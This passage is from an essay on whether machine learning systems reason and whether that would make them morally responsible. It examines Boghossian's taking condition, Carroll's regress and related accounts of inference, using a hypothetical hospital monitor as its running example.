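# Do machine learning systems reason, and would that make them morally responsible?

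## The question and the argument

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Such programs now read medical scans, trade shares and answer questions in ordinary language. People who work with them say that a system "concluded" something or "changed its mind", and when its output hurts someone they ask who is to blame. This raises two philosophical questions. Does a learning system ever reason, or does it only produce the results that a reasoner would have reached? If it does reason, could the system itself deserve the blame?

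According to one argument, machine learning systems reason and can therefore be morally responsible. On this view, a machine reasons if it draws conclusions by rules, revises them on new evidence and rejects data that do not fit, and anything that reasons can be morally responsible. The argument draws on several authors and is not the work of any one of them. Judging it requires some understanding of what these machines are.

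### What a learning system is

Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, counting some more heavily than others, and sends a result to the next layer. The weights on the connections set how heavily each number counts, and so determine what the network does. Training adjusts these weights a little at a time, over many examples, so that the network makes fewer errors on some task, without an engineer writing down the resulting rule.

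Imagine a hospital monitor of this kind. Its makers trained a neural network on the records of past patients, each labelled with what became of the patient. At the bedside the monitor reads the heart rate continuously and the blood tests as the laboratory returns them. It estimates how much danger the patient is in and decides whether to call a doctor. ("Reads", "estimates" and "decides" are the words any engineer would use of it, and they settle nothing about whether it reasons.)

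Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, describes training on labelled cases as a form of induction, inference in which the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The training procedure selects a rule that fits the old cases, such as past patients' records, and the finished system applies that rule to new ones. This assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. It also requires limits on which rules the procedure can select, because many rules will fit the same records about equally well but give different predictions for the next patient. These limits come from the choices of the people who build the system.

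Much of the recent argument about machine reasoning concerns large language models, which are a different sort of neural network. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that engineers first train such a model on trillions of words to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given "To be or not to", the model should assign a high probability to "be". Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers then turns the predictor into an assistant. Reasoning models are also trained to write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, so the written steps can help produce the answer, though whether they do in a given case has to be tested. The hospital could add a model like this to its monitor and have it write a short note on the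 patient before each decision.

Describing the task a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. Later training also optimises language models for things besides prediction. Similarly, the monitor was trained only to minimise error on old records, but that leaves open what sort of computation the training produced.

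### From explicit logic to learned knowledge

Artificial intelligence began with nearly the opposite method. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. In the paper's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises, including that the desk and the car are at home, that one can walk at home, and that one can drive in the county. It deduces that the man can walk to the car, that he will then be at the car, and that he can drive on from there. Its final conclusion is an imperative sentence, which the program carries out.

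McCarthy expected the advice taker to need only one rule for deduction, which would combine modus ponens with the substitution of particular things for variables. Modus ponens is the rule that from "if p then q" and "p" one may conclude "q". He thought the program's intelligence, "if any", would lie in the procedures that choose which premises to use, rather than in the rule itself, since applying the rule to everything the program knew would take too long. This is still a reason not to be too impressed by a machine's ability to use modus ponens.

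McCarthy's long-term goal was for programs to learn, but he held that a program must be able to take in a fact it was told before it could learn that fact for itself. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said McCarthy's paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", in the discussion printed with it.

The programme of explicit logic then ran into practical problems. Bottou (2011), in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, recalls that ordinary data proved very hard to convert into a consistent set of logical sentences, and that the search through possible formulas often grew explosively. Vision was a notorious example. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski on early programs that could handle rectangular blocks, all painted the same under fixed lighting, but could not be scaled up to real scenes. Researchers turned to learning from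 data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence* describe this outcome as historically odd, since logic dominated the field when it began but has given way to other techniques. Belle thinks it is too early to dismiss logic, because modern logics can handle probabilities and continuous quantities and can work together with neural networks. Still, large language models reverse McCarthy's order, since they learn from text first and reliably follow instructions only after further training.

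If machines no longer work by explicit deduction, defining reasoning that way excludes most of them at the outset. Bottou defined it more broadly as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraically" means that pieces of knowledge can be combined by rules, as numbers can. The pieces need not be sentences. Bottou's example is a program that must put names to faces, for which labelled photographs are scarce. Examples are much easier to collect for a related task, telling whether two pictures show the same person, because two faces in one photograph usually belong to different people and faces in successive video frames usually belong to the same person. Engineers train a module on the easier task, detach the part that has learned to describe faces, and join it to a new part that needs only a few labelled examples. The combined program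 can name faces better than one trained on either task's data alone.

Bottou calls this a rudimentary form of reasoning and sees no gulf between it and logical inference, which fits the same definition. The definition is so broad that Bottou's own list of reasoning systems includes astrology and mythology, which manipulate their content to answer new questions but predict almost nothing. Meeting it therefore does not set a system apart much, and is not yet a reason to hold the system to account.

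### The five steps

The argument from reasoning to responsibility uses a stricter definition than Bottou's. It runs as follows.

1. To reason is to apply inference rules to first-order states, to revise conclusions when new evidence arrives, and to reject anomalous data.
2. Some machine learning systems do all three.
3. So some machine learning systems reason.
4. Whatever reasons in this way can be morally responsible.
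5. So some machine learning systems can be morally responsible.

In step 1, inference means coming to accept a conclusion on the basis of premises already accepted. Modus ponens is the standard example of a valid rule, and the last part of the argument uses it when applied to any one system: if the system reasons in this way, it can be responsible; it does reason in this way; so it can be responsible. Affirming the consequent looks similar but is invalid. It goes from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". For example, if a patient is bleeding, the pulse rises, but a raised pulse does not show that the patient is bleeding, because a fever would also raise it.

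A first-order state is a belief-like state about the world, such as a state of the monitor that carries the information that this patient's pulse is 130. A higher-order state is about one's own beliefs, or about how propositions support each other. If the monitor had a state to the effect that its estimate was unreliable, or that a fast pulse is good evidence of danger, that state would be higher-order. This distinction is unrelated to first-order logic, which is a formal language for saying that some or all objects have certain properties or stand in certain relations. A sentence in first-order logic can be about one's own beliefs. The advice taker, a machine designed around ordinary logic, was to have a routine that recorded observations about its own list of sentences, which comes close to a higher-order state.

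Step 1 defines reasoning functionally, by which inputs cause a system's states and which conclusions and actions those states cause. "Mousetrap" is also defined by function, so a mousetrap can be made of wood or wire. Likewise, this definition of reasoning does not require a reasoner to have neurons or conscious experience.

The monitor would exercise the three capacities as follows. It would infer that a patient is in danger from two readings and the rule that anyone with a pulse above 130 and a high lactate level (a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen) is in danger. It would revise that conclusion by lowering its estimate and cancelling the call if both readings returned to normal an hour later. If the laboratory reported a potassium level that would normally disturb the heartbeat badly, but the pulse held steady at 75, it would reject the potassium figure as the likely result of a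 spoiled sample. Even rejecting data needs only first-order states, since a spoiled sample is a fact about the world and not about the monitor's beliefs.

### What "responsible" means

Suppose one night the monitor stays silent and the patient dies. The monitor is causally responsible if its silence helped cause the death, and a loose cable could be responsible in the same sense. Legal responsibility falls on whoever the law requires to pay or allows a court to punish, which can be a hospital or manufacturer that did nothing wrong. Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, mentions a liability fund attached to the AI system as one way to compensate people it harms, which would work whether or not anyone was at fault.

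To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, this kind of blame looks back at the deed, and the person deserves it whether or not it will improve anybody's behaviour. It is directed at the attitude the deed revealed, specifically whether the agent showed proper regard for others. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, grants that one may call a thermostat causally responsible for a cold room, but holds that the appropriate response to its failure is repair, not moral condemnation. The five-step argument concerns whether the monitor differs from the thermostat in this respect.

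The phrase "can be" in steps 4 and 5 is ambiguous. It may mean that the system as it stands has whatever makes blame fitting when it does wrong, or only that nothing about being a machine rules this out. Most published support is for the weaker claim. Williams, whose essay is closest to the whole argument, points out that a network trained on medical images can learn to recognise signs of a disease that nobody listed for it, and treats this as a way of identifying reasons. He concludes that an AI meeting all the criteria for moral responsibility may exist at some point. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds no conceptual bar to an AI having what the philosopher John Rawls called the first moral power, roughly a sense of justice, and states that this finding does not depend on any present system having it. A hospital that wants to know whether the monitor on its ward is morally responsible needs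 the stronger claim, which requires the three capacities in step 1 to be enough on their own.

### Where the critics part ways

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so anyone who rejects one of them must find fault with a premise.

Philosophers who think that reasoning takes more than the right pattern of causes and effects object to step 1. The best-known requirement they add is Paul Boghossian's taking condition, which says that the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Others require an inner life. The newsletter essay *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* holds that AI produces outputs like those of a reasoning human, but without the interiority that reasoning needs. A critic of this sort can accept that the monitor passes every test and still deny that it reasons. Bottou's view that reasoning takes *less* than step 1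 requires doesn't threaten the argument, which only needs the three capacities to be sufficient for reasoning.

People who object to step 2 may accept the definition but doubt that any machine meets it. They usually suspect that language models match new problems to memorised ones, and they point to models that fail when someone slightly alters a familiar puzzle. This evidence deserves attention, but the studies of altered problems that Millière and Buckner cite date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since. Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini raise a more philosophical doubt. They examined a representative class of learning agents and found no epistemically justified induction in them. This counts against step 2 only if applying an inference rule requires being justified in using it. On the functional reading, a monitor could apply its learned rule correctly even if only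 the people who chose the records were justified in relying on that rule.

Step 4 seems the weakest of the three premises. A four-year-old draws conclusions, changes her mind when shown that she was wrong, and refuses to believe her brother's story about a dragon in the garage. She reasons, but nobody holds her morally responsible as they would an adult. The monitor may lack whatever she lacks. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the missing element is commitment to a norm, which includes being ready to accept criticism for breaking it and is more than a disposition to behave as the norm requires. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think a machine could in principle meet the usual conditions of control and knowledge, but would have difficulty meeting the requirement that an agent be aware of its actions as its own. Both views leave open whether a machine could ever be responsible, but imply that reasoning in the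 sense of step 1 would not make it responsible.

One can therefore consistently accept step 3 and reject step 5, holding that the monitor reasons but that blaming it would be a mistake. Sparrow et al. (2025) raise a difficulty for this position in *The Testimony Gap*. They note that most people who have considered the matter deny that machines can be moral agents. But following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that asserting something is an action, and so only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons in discourse. If they are right, anyone who denies that the monitor is a moral agent must also deny that its note to the doctor offers reasons in the full sense. The objection has most force for someone who thinks of reasoning as something people do with one another, by making claims and answering for them. Step 1 does not require claims or an audience, so a monitor that never wrote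 a note could still satisfy it.

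## Choosing what counts as reasoning

Whether the hospital monitor reasons depends partly on what we count as reasoning. Some philosophers require only that a conclusion have the right causes. Others require a thinker who can consider, in words, whether one thing follows from another. Step 1 of the five-step argument requires fairly little, since it mentions only first-order states and what they do. There are serious arguments for requiring more, and anyone who applies step 1 to a machine has to address them.

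In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. This is modus ponens, and he does it without effort. What makes it an inference rather than three thoughts that happen to occur one after another?

### The right kind of cause

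All sides agree that the premises must help cause the conclusion. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies defends a causal account, on which an inference requires only that a thinker's representation of the conclusion depend causally, in the right way, on her representations of the premises. (A representation is a state with content, such as a belief.) She need not also represent that the premises support the conclusion.

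Suppose you have planned a bike ride with a friend who always cancels when it rains, and you hear a forecast of rain. You conclude that the ride is off without considering whether the forecast supports this. Or you might go to bed wondering what your friend will do and wake up knowing. Smithies counts the overnight case as unconscious inference, because what you know in the morning depends on what you already knew about your friend. If your belief about your friend had been a lucky guess, you would not know that the ride was off.

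Small children and animals give the causal account much of its appeal. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog hears the same door and fetches its ball. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know without inferring it. But a toddler who knows only a few words presumably has no concept of one proposition supporting another.

A causal account can also specify the mechanism. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) take the core of inference to be a "bare inferential transition", a step from one sentence-like mental representation to another, guided by a rule built into the system's architecture. The thinker does not look the rule up. The system is built to follow it, much as the gears of a mechanical adding machine are built to carry a one.

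These two accounts would treat the monitor differently. Smithies is concerned with representations that belong to the thinker rather than to a subsystem inside the thinker, and suggests that a state may belong to the thinker only if its contents are accessible to consciousness. If so, an unconscious monitor would fail even this standard. The definition of a bare inferential transition does not mention consciousness, but it requires sentence-like states, and a network trained on pulse rates and blood tests may have none.

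Both accounts also have to deal with deviant causation, in which one belief causes another in the wrong way. Boghossian retells an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. I see Aline and believe that I see her. The belief startles me into dropping my coffee, the coffee stains my shirt, and I come to believe that my shirt is stained. The belief about Aline helped cause the belief about the shirt, but I did not infer the second from the first.

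Banning detours through the outside world would not be enough to exclude such cases, as an example from John Turri that Smithies quotes shows. Because of a random malfunction in his brain, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The lettuce is not his reason for believing this. Something similar could happen in the monitor. A pulse reading of 135 might take up one character more than the software allows for, and the overflow might happen to switch the state for "patient in danger" from off to on. The reading would have caused the conclusion, and the conclusion might even be true, but the monitor would not have inferred it.

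An engineer could detect a fault like this by varying the readings. A pulse of 99 would leave the state off, and a pulse of 100 would switch it on even in a small child, for whom 100 is normal, because the state depends only on the number of characters. In a real inference, the conclusion depends on the content of the premises.

Dependence on content may still not be enough for reasoning. Boghossian describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The link is direct, reliable and sensitive to what the first thought is about, but he is not drawing a conclusion. Smithies replies that the man most likely already believed this, and that his moment of fun merely reminded him of it. If the belief is new, the story gives too little detail for us to tell whether he made an association or a very bad inference.

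This is a fair reply to the example, but it leaves "the right way" undefined. Smithies doubts that anyone can define it in simpler terms and thinks we may have to treat inference as a basic notion. A person judging a machine can still rule out obvious accidents and check whether a premise produced a new conclusion or only triggered an old one.

### The taking condition

Boghossian draws a different lesson from the depressive. He thinks the man does not see the fun as supporting the conclusion about suffering. He therefore adopts the taking condition, under which a thinker must draw the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it. The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inference as judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian's version is weaker. The premises need not be true or really support the conclusion, because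 a person who reasons badly is still reasoning.

He gives several reasons for the condition. One is that inference is something a person does to work out what her beliefs support, not something that merely happens in her. Another concerns the difference between deduction and induction. A scientist need not mind that his premises do not guarantee his conclusion, but a mathematician should. Both could have the same premises and conclusion in mind, so the difference seems to lie in how each takes them to be related.

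The condition would also explain why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody believes a person who claims to have inferred it from them in a single step. An ordinary person cannot see that the axioms support the theorem without going through a proof. But a designer, who can wire in any transition, could build a creature that moved directly from the axioms to the theorem. So a correct answer alone does not show that a machine inferred it.

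In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) adds an argument from a kind of incoherence that Ulf Hlobil described. Saying "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference" is in some way self-defeating. This is puzzling because an inference is an act, and it is unclear how an act could contradict a judgement. The puzzle disappears if the thinker made the inference because she took the premises to support the conclusion, since the judgement then contradicts what she took to be true.

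From the outside, a change in what a system treats as evidence for what can look just like a change in its picture of the world. Someone could test the monitor by telling it that a fast pulse is no evidence of danger in patients on a certain drug, then checking whether it stops inferring danger in those patients. A system with only first-order states could pass this test by storing the fact that patients on the drug have fast pulses anyway.

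#### Responsibility for one's inferences

Boghossian relies most on an argument about responsibility. We criticise people as less rational when they reason badly, but not for the associations that occur to them or the automatic processing in their visual system. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and nobody is at fault for seeing them that way, though a person who knows about the illusion and still believes the lines are unequal may be. Psychologists since Hermann von Helmholtz have called such processing "unconscious inference", and Boghossian accepts the term as long as it does not hide this difference in responsibility. He argues that a person is responsible for an inference only if she performed it, and that taking the premises to support the conclusion is one clear way for the move between them to be something she does. He does not claim to have proved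 that it is the only way.

Mark Richard, whose objections Boghossian discusses, thinks that people can be responsible for reasoning they did not perform. A vice-president for quality control is responsible for what comes off the assembly line, although she makes none of it herself. Similarly, when a conclusion comes to mind, I can check it and decide whether to keep it. Boghossian answers that this makes me responsible for the belief, which might have come from mere association, but not for the reasoning that led to it. He also gives the example of a man who doesn't know he is colour-blind. The man's judgements about colour are faulty, but they don't count against his rationality until he finds out.

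Smithies's stronger objection is that the argument proves too much. We also hold people responsible for beliefs they base directly on what they see, and Boghossian agrees that forming these beliefs involves no taking. Toddlers act for good and bad reasons but aren't open to blame as adults are. Smithies thinks they lack the capacity to reflect on their reasons and adjust their beliefs and actions accordingly. A toddler could therefore make inferences without being responsible for them, and so could the monitor.

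### Carroll's regress

The taking condition faces a difficulty of its own, which comes from a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. It concerns what happens if one treats a rule of inference as one more thing to accept. Let p be "it rained in the night" and q be "the streets are wet". A woman accepts two premises:

- A: p.
- B: If p, then q.

She has not yet concluded q. Someone tells her that before she may do so, she must also accept that her premises are enough for the conclusion. She agrees, and adds a third premise:

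- C: If A and B are true, then q.

Now she has three premises, and q is still not among the things she accepts. To get it, she has to go from A, B and C to q. If every such step requires her to accept that the premises are enough, she needs a fourth:

- D: If A, B and C are true, then q.

After D comes E, which covers A to D, and so on without end. Each new premise is true and she readily accepts it, but she never arrives at q. With C added, she accepts A and B, and she accepts that if A and B, then q. To reach q, she still has to apply modus ponens, as she did at the beginning, but now to longer sentences.

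So at some point a reasoner has to move from what she accepts to the conclusion without first accepting anything else. McCarthy's advice taker was consistent with this, because modus ponens was to be part of its procedure and not one of its premises. A language model that states modus ponens correctly has produced only something like premise C, which doesn't show whether it infers q from A and B.

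The regress threatens the taking condition because the natural way to "take" premises to support a conclusion is to believe that they do, and this belief looks much like C. If the belief serves as a premise, the regress begins. Boghossian considers the suggestion that it stays in the background instead. But a premise differs from a background belief because the conclusion rests on the premise, and that relation is what a theory of inference has to explain.

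A parallel problem arises for justification. An inference could hardly yield a justified conclusion if the thinker's belief that the premises support the conclusion were unjustified. She would therefore need grounds for that belief, and she would probably have to get them by inference, using modus ponens among other rules. Even if she already had the grounds, she would still have to apply the general belief to the particular case, which looks like another inference.

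Perhaps taking is more like an intuition, in which the premises simply seem to support the conclusion. Like a visual experience, an intuition needs no justification. That deals with the demand for grounds but not with the problem of application, which is why Boghossian thought in 2012 that the proposal failed. He later changed his mind. As Smithies reports, Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, compares the taking state to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention is conditional, but it guides his stroke without his having to reason. Smithies thinks the player does make a quick, unconscious inference from the intention and the belief that the ball is coming to his left. He admits that he has not shown non-inferential guidance to be incoherent, but he objects that nobody has produced a convincing example of it.

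### Following a rule

Boghossian's main answer in 2012 was that to infer is to follow a rule. Somebody who follows the rule "Answer any email that calls for an answer immediately upon receipt" treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to reply. Following a rule therefore includes taking one thing to be a reason for another, and no extra belief is needed. The proposal would also explain why inference is so general. Anyone who can draw the conclusion about the wet streets can draw one about Malament-Hogarth space-times from two premises of the same form, without having much idea what one is.

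Boghossian considers three accounts of what following a rule consists in and rejects them all. The first is that I have the rule in mind and apply it. But then I must note that the rule tells me to answer emails, note that an email has arrived, and conclude that I should answer it. That is an inference, so each inference would require another. The second is that a person is disposed to behave as the rule requires. But the rule covers every case, including sentences too long for her to take in, where she has no such disposition. We also want to say that she is disposed to draw the conclusion *because* she follows the rule, and a disposition cannot explain itself. The third is that some mechanism in her brain encodes the rule and produces the conclusion automatically. He says this might describe quick, involuntary thinking well enough, but it leaves out the person, who is aware or can become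 aware of why she moves from one belief to another.

Boghossian therefore accepts that rule-following is basic and that nobody can analyse it. He acknowledges that this makes it difficult to see what natural process inference could be. The difficulty is greater for anyone judging a machine. If no arrangement of states and causes amounts to following a rule, then examining the monitor's states and causes could not establish that it follows one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid this outcome by holding that a rule in the architecture is enough for implicit taking. For explicit taking, they require a richer transition that the subject is disposed to endorse. Boghossian would presumably place their bare transitions with the automatic mechanisms that he sets aside.

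Asking the reasoner does not settle the matter either. Boghossian discusses a proposal on which the rain is the man's reason because he would mention it if asked why he thinks the streets are wet. Boghossian replies that such an answer may be very good evidence about the man's reason but cannot make the rain his reason, because a reason must have helped cause the belief. People are often sincerely wrong about why they did something. The same caution applies to a language model that explains its answer after giving it.

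### Ruling out possibilities

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, agrees that reasoning must reflect the thinker's own view of her evidence, but he thinks rules are the wrong place to look for it. Take a woman who knows that Socrates is human and that if he is human, he is mortal. A rule of reasoning for this case would run roughly as follows: if you may rationally believe that p, and that if p then q, then you may rationally believe that q. This rule is about beliefs. To get from it to a conclusion about Socrates, she would have to reason like this:

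1. If I may believe that Socrates is human, and that if he is human he is mortal, then I may believe that he is mortal.
2. I may believe both of those things.
3. So I may believe that he is mortal.

This is another use of modus ponens, so the rule has not explained how she uses modus ponens. Valaris thinks the underlying trouble is that the rule directs her attention to her own beliefs, when she is supposed to be thinking about Socrates. Without the mention of beliefs, the rule becomes a general statement about propositions, which contains no instruction for her to follow.

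His alternative starts from possibilities, or ways things might be. Understanding a statement means being able to recognise the possibilities in which it is true, and believing it means ruling out those in which it is false. In the example of the wet streets, the man has already ruled out every possibility in which his premises are false. To see that wet streets follow, he has to rule out any possibility in which the premises are true and the streets are dry. Since the premises are true in every possibility he has left, he thereby rules out dry streets altogether, which is what it means to believe that the streets are wet. Taking the premises to support the conclusion is therefore the same act as drawing it, so he doesn't need Carroll's extra premise to get from one to the other.

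The man could have failed to perform this act. People sometimes believe that p, and that if p then q, without ever putting the two together. Valaris allows for this by counting as "possibilities" some scenarios that prove impossible on inspection, such as one in which both premises hold and the streets are dry. The thinker has to notice that such a scenario is not a real possibility.

A critic may suspect that this noticing is itself a small inference. Valaris compares it to recognising a face, or to a good chess player's ability to see what a position allows without deriving it from the rules. He grants that such abilities need explaining as much as reasoning does, but psychologists can study them, unlike unanalysable rule-following. His account also fits the finding that people reason better about familiar things than about meaningless symbols, even when the tasks have the same logical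 form. If he is right, a machine that reasons well about patients but poorly about nonsense words may still be reasoning.

The account matters for step 1 because it suggests that a thinker could satisfy the taking condition while thinking only about the world. But it doesn't automatically extend to machines. Valaris is describing an activity that a person controls, and he excludes, for example, reading emotions from faces, because we have no view of the evidence we are using. He also requires that a taking be open to criticism. His example is Tom, who thinks that spots on the face are the mark of a demon and infers that the person will soon die. Tom is right, because the spots come from a fatal disease, but he has no justification for taking them as evidence. If a monitor had learned a sound link from unsound records, we could similarly ask whether its makers were justified in relying on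 that link, but it is less clear that we could ask this about the monitor itself.

### Pettit's robot

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a small robot that falls just short of reasoning. It moves around on a table top and sets upright any cylinder that has fallen over. Its goal is to keep the cylinders standing, and it has states that track which ones have fallen, which Pettit is willing to call beliefs. The robot's behaviour is even rational, because it does what would achieve its goal if its beliefs were true. But in a passage from 2007 that Boghossian quotes, Pettit denies that such creatures can reason, however flexible they become, because they have attitudes about cylinders but not about propositions. They cannot ask whether two of their beliefs are consistent, or whether one follows from another, and then pay attention to the answer because they want their beliefs to be right.

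In *Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning*, Pettit develops this into a contrast between robotic and reasoned rationality. A robotic thinker that believes p, and believes that if p then q, goes on to believe q. A reasoner believes "*so* q", and has a further belief, which Pettit calls a linking belief, about how the situation in the premises is connected with the one in the conclusion. He illustrates it with an old riddle. A man who has no brothers or sisters says of somebody that "that man's father is my father's son". Few people see the answer without holding the case in mind and asking what follows. The speaker is his father's only son, so he is that man's father, so that man is his son.

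Pettit thinks that language makes this possible. A thinker can use a sentence to present a situation to herself and then ask about it, as in "p: is that really so?" She can also reason with others. Two people who disagree can find out whether they started from different premises or disagree about what follows. If they disagree about what follows, they can test the supposed link on other examples.

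All this may sound too intellectual for a child. Boghossian describes a boy, Luke, who is playing hide-and-seek with his friend Drew and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were behind the tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke is surely reasoning, but he may not have the concept of a proposition, or of one proposition following from another. Pettit answers that a linking belief can be about the particular case and need not involve a general principle, or even the concept of a reason. He also accepts Carroll's lesson that the linking belief cannot be a further premise.

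A reasoner also doesn't have to go through every step deliberately. Pettit compares her to a singing cowboy who lets the cattle walk on their own and rides in only when one strays. Her thinking can run automatically as long as active reasoning would take over if something looked wrong. One could build the monitor this way, with a neural network making the routine estimates and a language model stepping in whenever the readings conflict. Besides producing the word "so", the language model would still need some state that concerned the link between the readings and the conclusion, and that state would have to influence what the monitor did.

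Pettit adds a social element. Any set of examples fits indefinitely many rules, so when a person who has seen a few regular shapes goes on to classify others, something must make it possible for her to get them wrong. If whatever seemed right to her were right, she would not be following a rule. Pettit suggests that people fix the rule together. They assume they are all classifying by the same property, and when they disagree they look for something that misled one of them, such as poor light or inattention. If reasoning requires such mutual correction, as he thinks it may, a monitor that only sent alarms would not meet the requirement, while one that doctors could challenge, and that could challenge them, would come closer.

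### Whether reflection is overrated

Hilary Kornblith argues in his book *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers give far too much importance to thoughts about one's own thoughts. *Reasoning and Reflection* (Boghossian 2016) sets out Kornblith's case and responds to it. In one example, Kornblith contrasts a frog with a piping plover. If someone rolls small metal pellets in front of a frog, it swallows one after another as if they were flies. A nesting plover feigns a broken wing to lure intruders away. If the same person walks past every day without disturbing the nest, the plover stops feigning injury for that person, but it starts again when a stranger takes the same path. The bird combines what it perceives with stored information about the past. Kornblith concludes that it reasons, because its representations interact on the basis of their content.

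People often reason without reflection too. In an example of Kornblith's, Ben is driving home and means to turn left on Main Street. He sees that construction is blocking the road, and stops believing that a left turn will get him home. It would be strange to insist that he must first think about his beliefs and his wish to keep them consistent. Kornblith also argues that requiring such reflection leads to a regress. If my reasoning requires a belief about my reasons, that belief must play an active part in the reasoning, or it would make no difference. But then I also need a belief about the role of that belief, and so on.

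Boghossian replies that interaction based on content is far too common to be reasoning. An alarm system moves from one informational state to another because of what those states are about. So does the mechanism of breathing, in which the brain makes the lungs work harder when sensors detect more carbon dioxide in the blood. He thinks the plover has a slightly more complicated wired-in rule than the frog. The frog's rule is to flick its tongue whenever it detects something like a fly, and the plover's is to feign injury only in some conditions.

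The alarm and the lungs are good counterexamples, since both fit Kornblith's description and hardly anyone would say that they reason. The reply about the plover is weaker. A rule with enough conditions can fit any finite record of behaviour, including that of the man who concluded that the streets were wet, so the existence of such a rule does not show that the plover isn't reasoning. A better test is whether the bird can combine information that neither evolution nor training prepared it to combine. The same test applies to the monitor, since its rule is fixed once training ends but it can still receive combinations of readings that were in none of the old records.

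Boghossian says that guidance can be tacit. A person who has just moved into a building may follow the instructions for the lift one by one, and a month later press the buttons while thinking about something else. The instructions still guide her, which becomes clear when something goes wrong and she tries to recall them. He thinks Ben's taking could be tacit in this way, and that fully reflective reasoning is an ideal that everyday reasoning only approximates. He answers the regress argument by saying that the belief that the premises support the conclusion could be a background condition for reasoning from them, rather than another premise. He found this option very hard to explain in 2012, and he does not claim to have worked it out.

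If taking can be tacit, people meet the condition more easily, but it is also harder to show that a machine fails it. If a taking can guide a person who has never noticed it or put it into words, its absence from a machine's output is only weak evidence that the machine lacks it. Smithies also doubts that tacit beliefs about support guide our inferences, since we sometimes believe that one thing supports another only because we find ourselves ready to infer the second when we suppose the first.

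Boghossian can distinguish people from plovers fairly clearly by people's capacity to judge and change their own rules of reasoning. For example, a person may come to think that modus ponens fails in certain complicated cases, decide not to use it there, and with some care stick to that decision. He thinks this capacity makes us responsible for our inferences. He would accept a single word for what plovers and people have in common, but he thinks we would still need to treat the two differently, because only people are fit to be blamed for how they reason.

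Even if he is right about that, it is a reason to keep the definition of reasoning in the five-step argument undemanding. Step 4 is supposed to get us from reasoning to responsibility. If a system must be responsible for its inferences to count as reasoning, step 4 gains some support, although responsibility for a bad inference is not yet moral responsibility for a death. But then we would have to decide that the machine is responsible for its inferences before we could accept step 2, so the argument could not help us find out whether it is. Under the causal standard, we can establish whether the monitor reasons before asking what, if anything, it is responsible for.

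The table shows what each standard would mean for the monitor. The verdicts assume that the monitor has beliefs, or something close enough to them, which needs checking separately.

| Standard | What it demands of a machine | What observation would show it | Could the hospital monitor meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction based on content (Kornblith) | States that carry information affect one another because of what they are about | A change in a reading, or in stored information about the patient, changes the conclusion to match | Yes, but so could a burglar alarm |
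| Causal dependence of the right kind (Smithies) | The system's own representations of the premises produce the conclusion, without accident or mere triggering | Altering one premise inside the system alters the conclusion as its content would lead one to expect | Probably, unless the states must be accessible to consciousness |
| Bare inferential transitions (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A rule in the architecture guides steps between sentence-like states | The same step occurs with new contents of the same form | Doubtful for a network trained on numbers; more likely with a language model added |
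| Ruling out possibilities (Valaris) | The system controls a search through ways things might be, and its view of the evidence is open to criticism | The conclusion appears when the last open possibility against it goes | Perhaps for the search; unclear for the control and the criticism |
| Taking condition (Boghossian) | The system takes the premises to support the conclusion and concludes because of that | Nothing decisive; the best evidence would be that it judges one of its own rules to be faulty and stops using it | Not as described; a language model might produce some of the evidence |
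| Linking beliefs (Pettit) | The system can use language to consider what follows from what, at least when something looks wrong | When someone challenges a link, the system tests it on other cases, and the result changes what it does | Not without a language model, and then only if the model's text affects the decision |

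## Checking whether the system has beliefs to reason from

To apply modus ponens to first-order states, a system needs states that amount to believing the premises. The monitor contains a number that rises with the patient's pulse, just as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the patient's temperature, and few people would say that the thermometer believes the patient has a fever.

### What makes a state a belief

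On the functional view, a state is a belief that p if it does what a belief that p does. When a nurse believes that a patient's pulse is 130, her belief carries information about the pulse, since she would probably not have it if the pulse were 80. It combines with her other beliefs to produce new ones, such as that the patient may be bleeding. It also guides what she does and says: she goes to the bedside, and answers "130" if a colleague asks. A state of the monitor that played the same part would be a belief about the pulse. The mercury in a thermometer carries information, but it does not combine with anything else to produce a conclusion.

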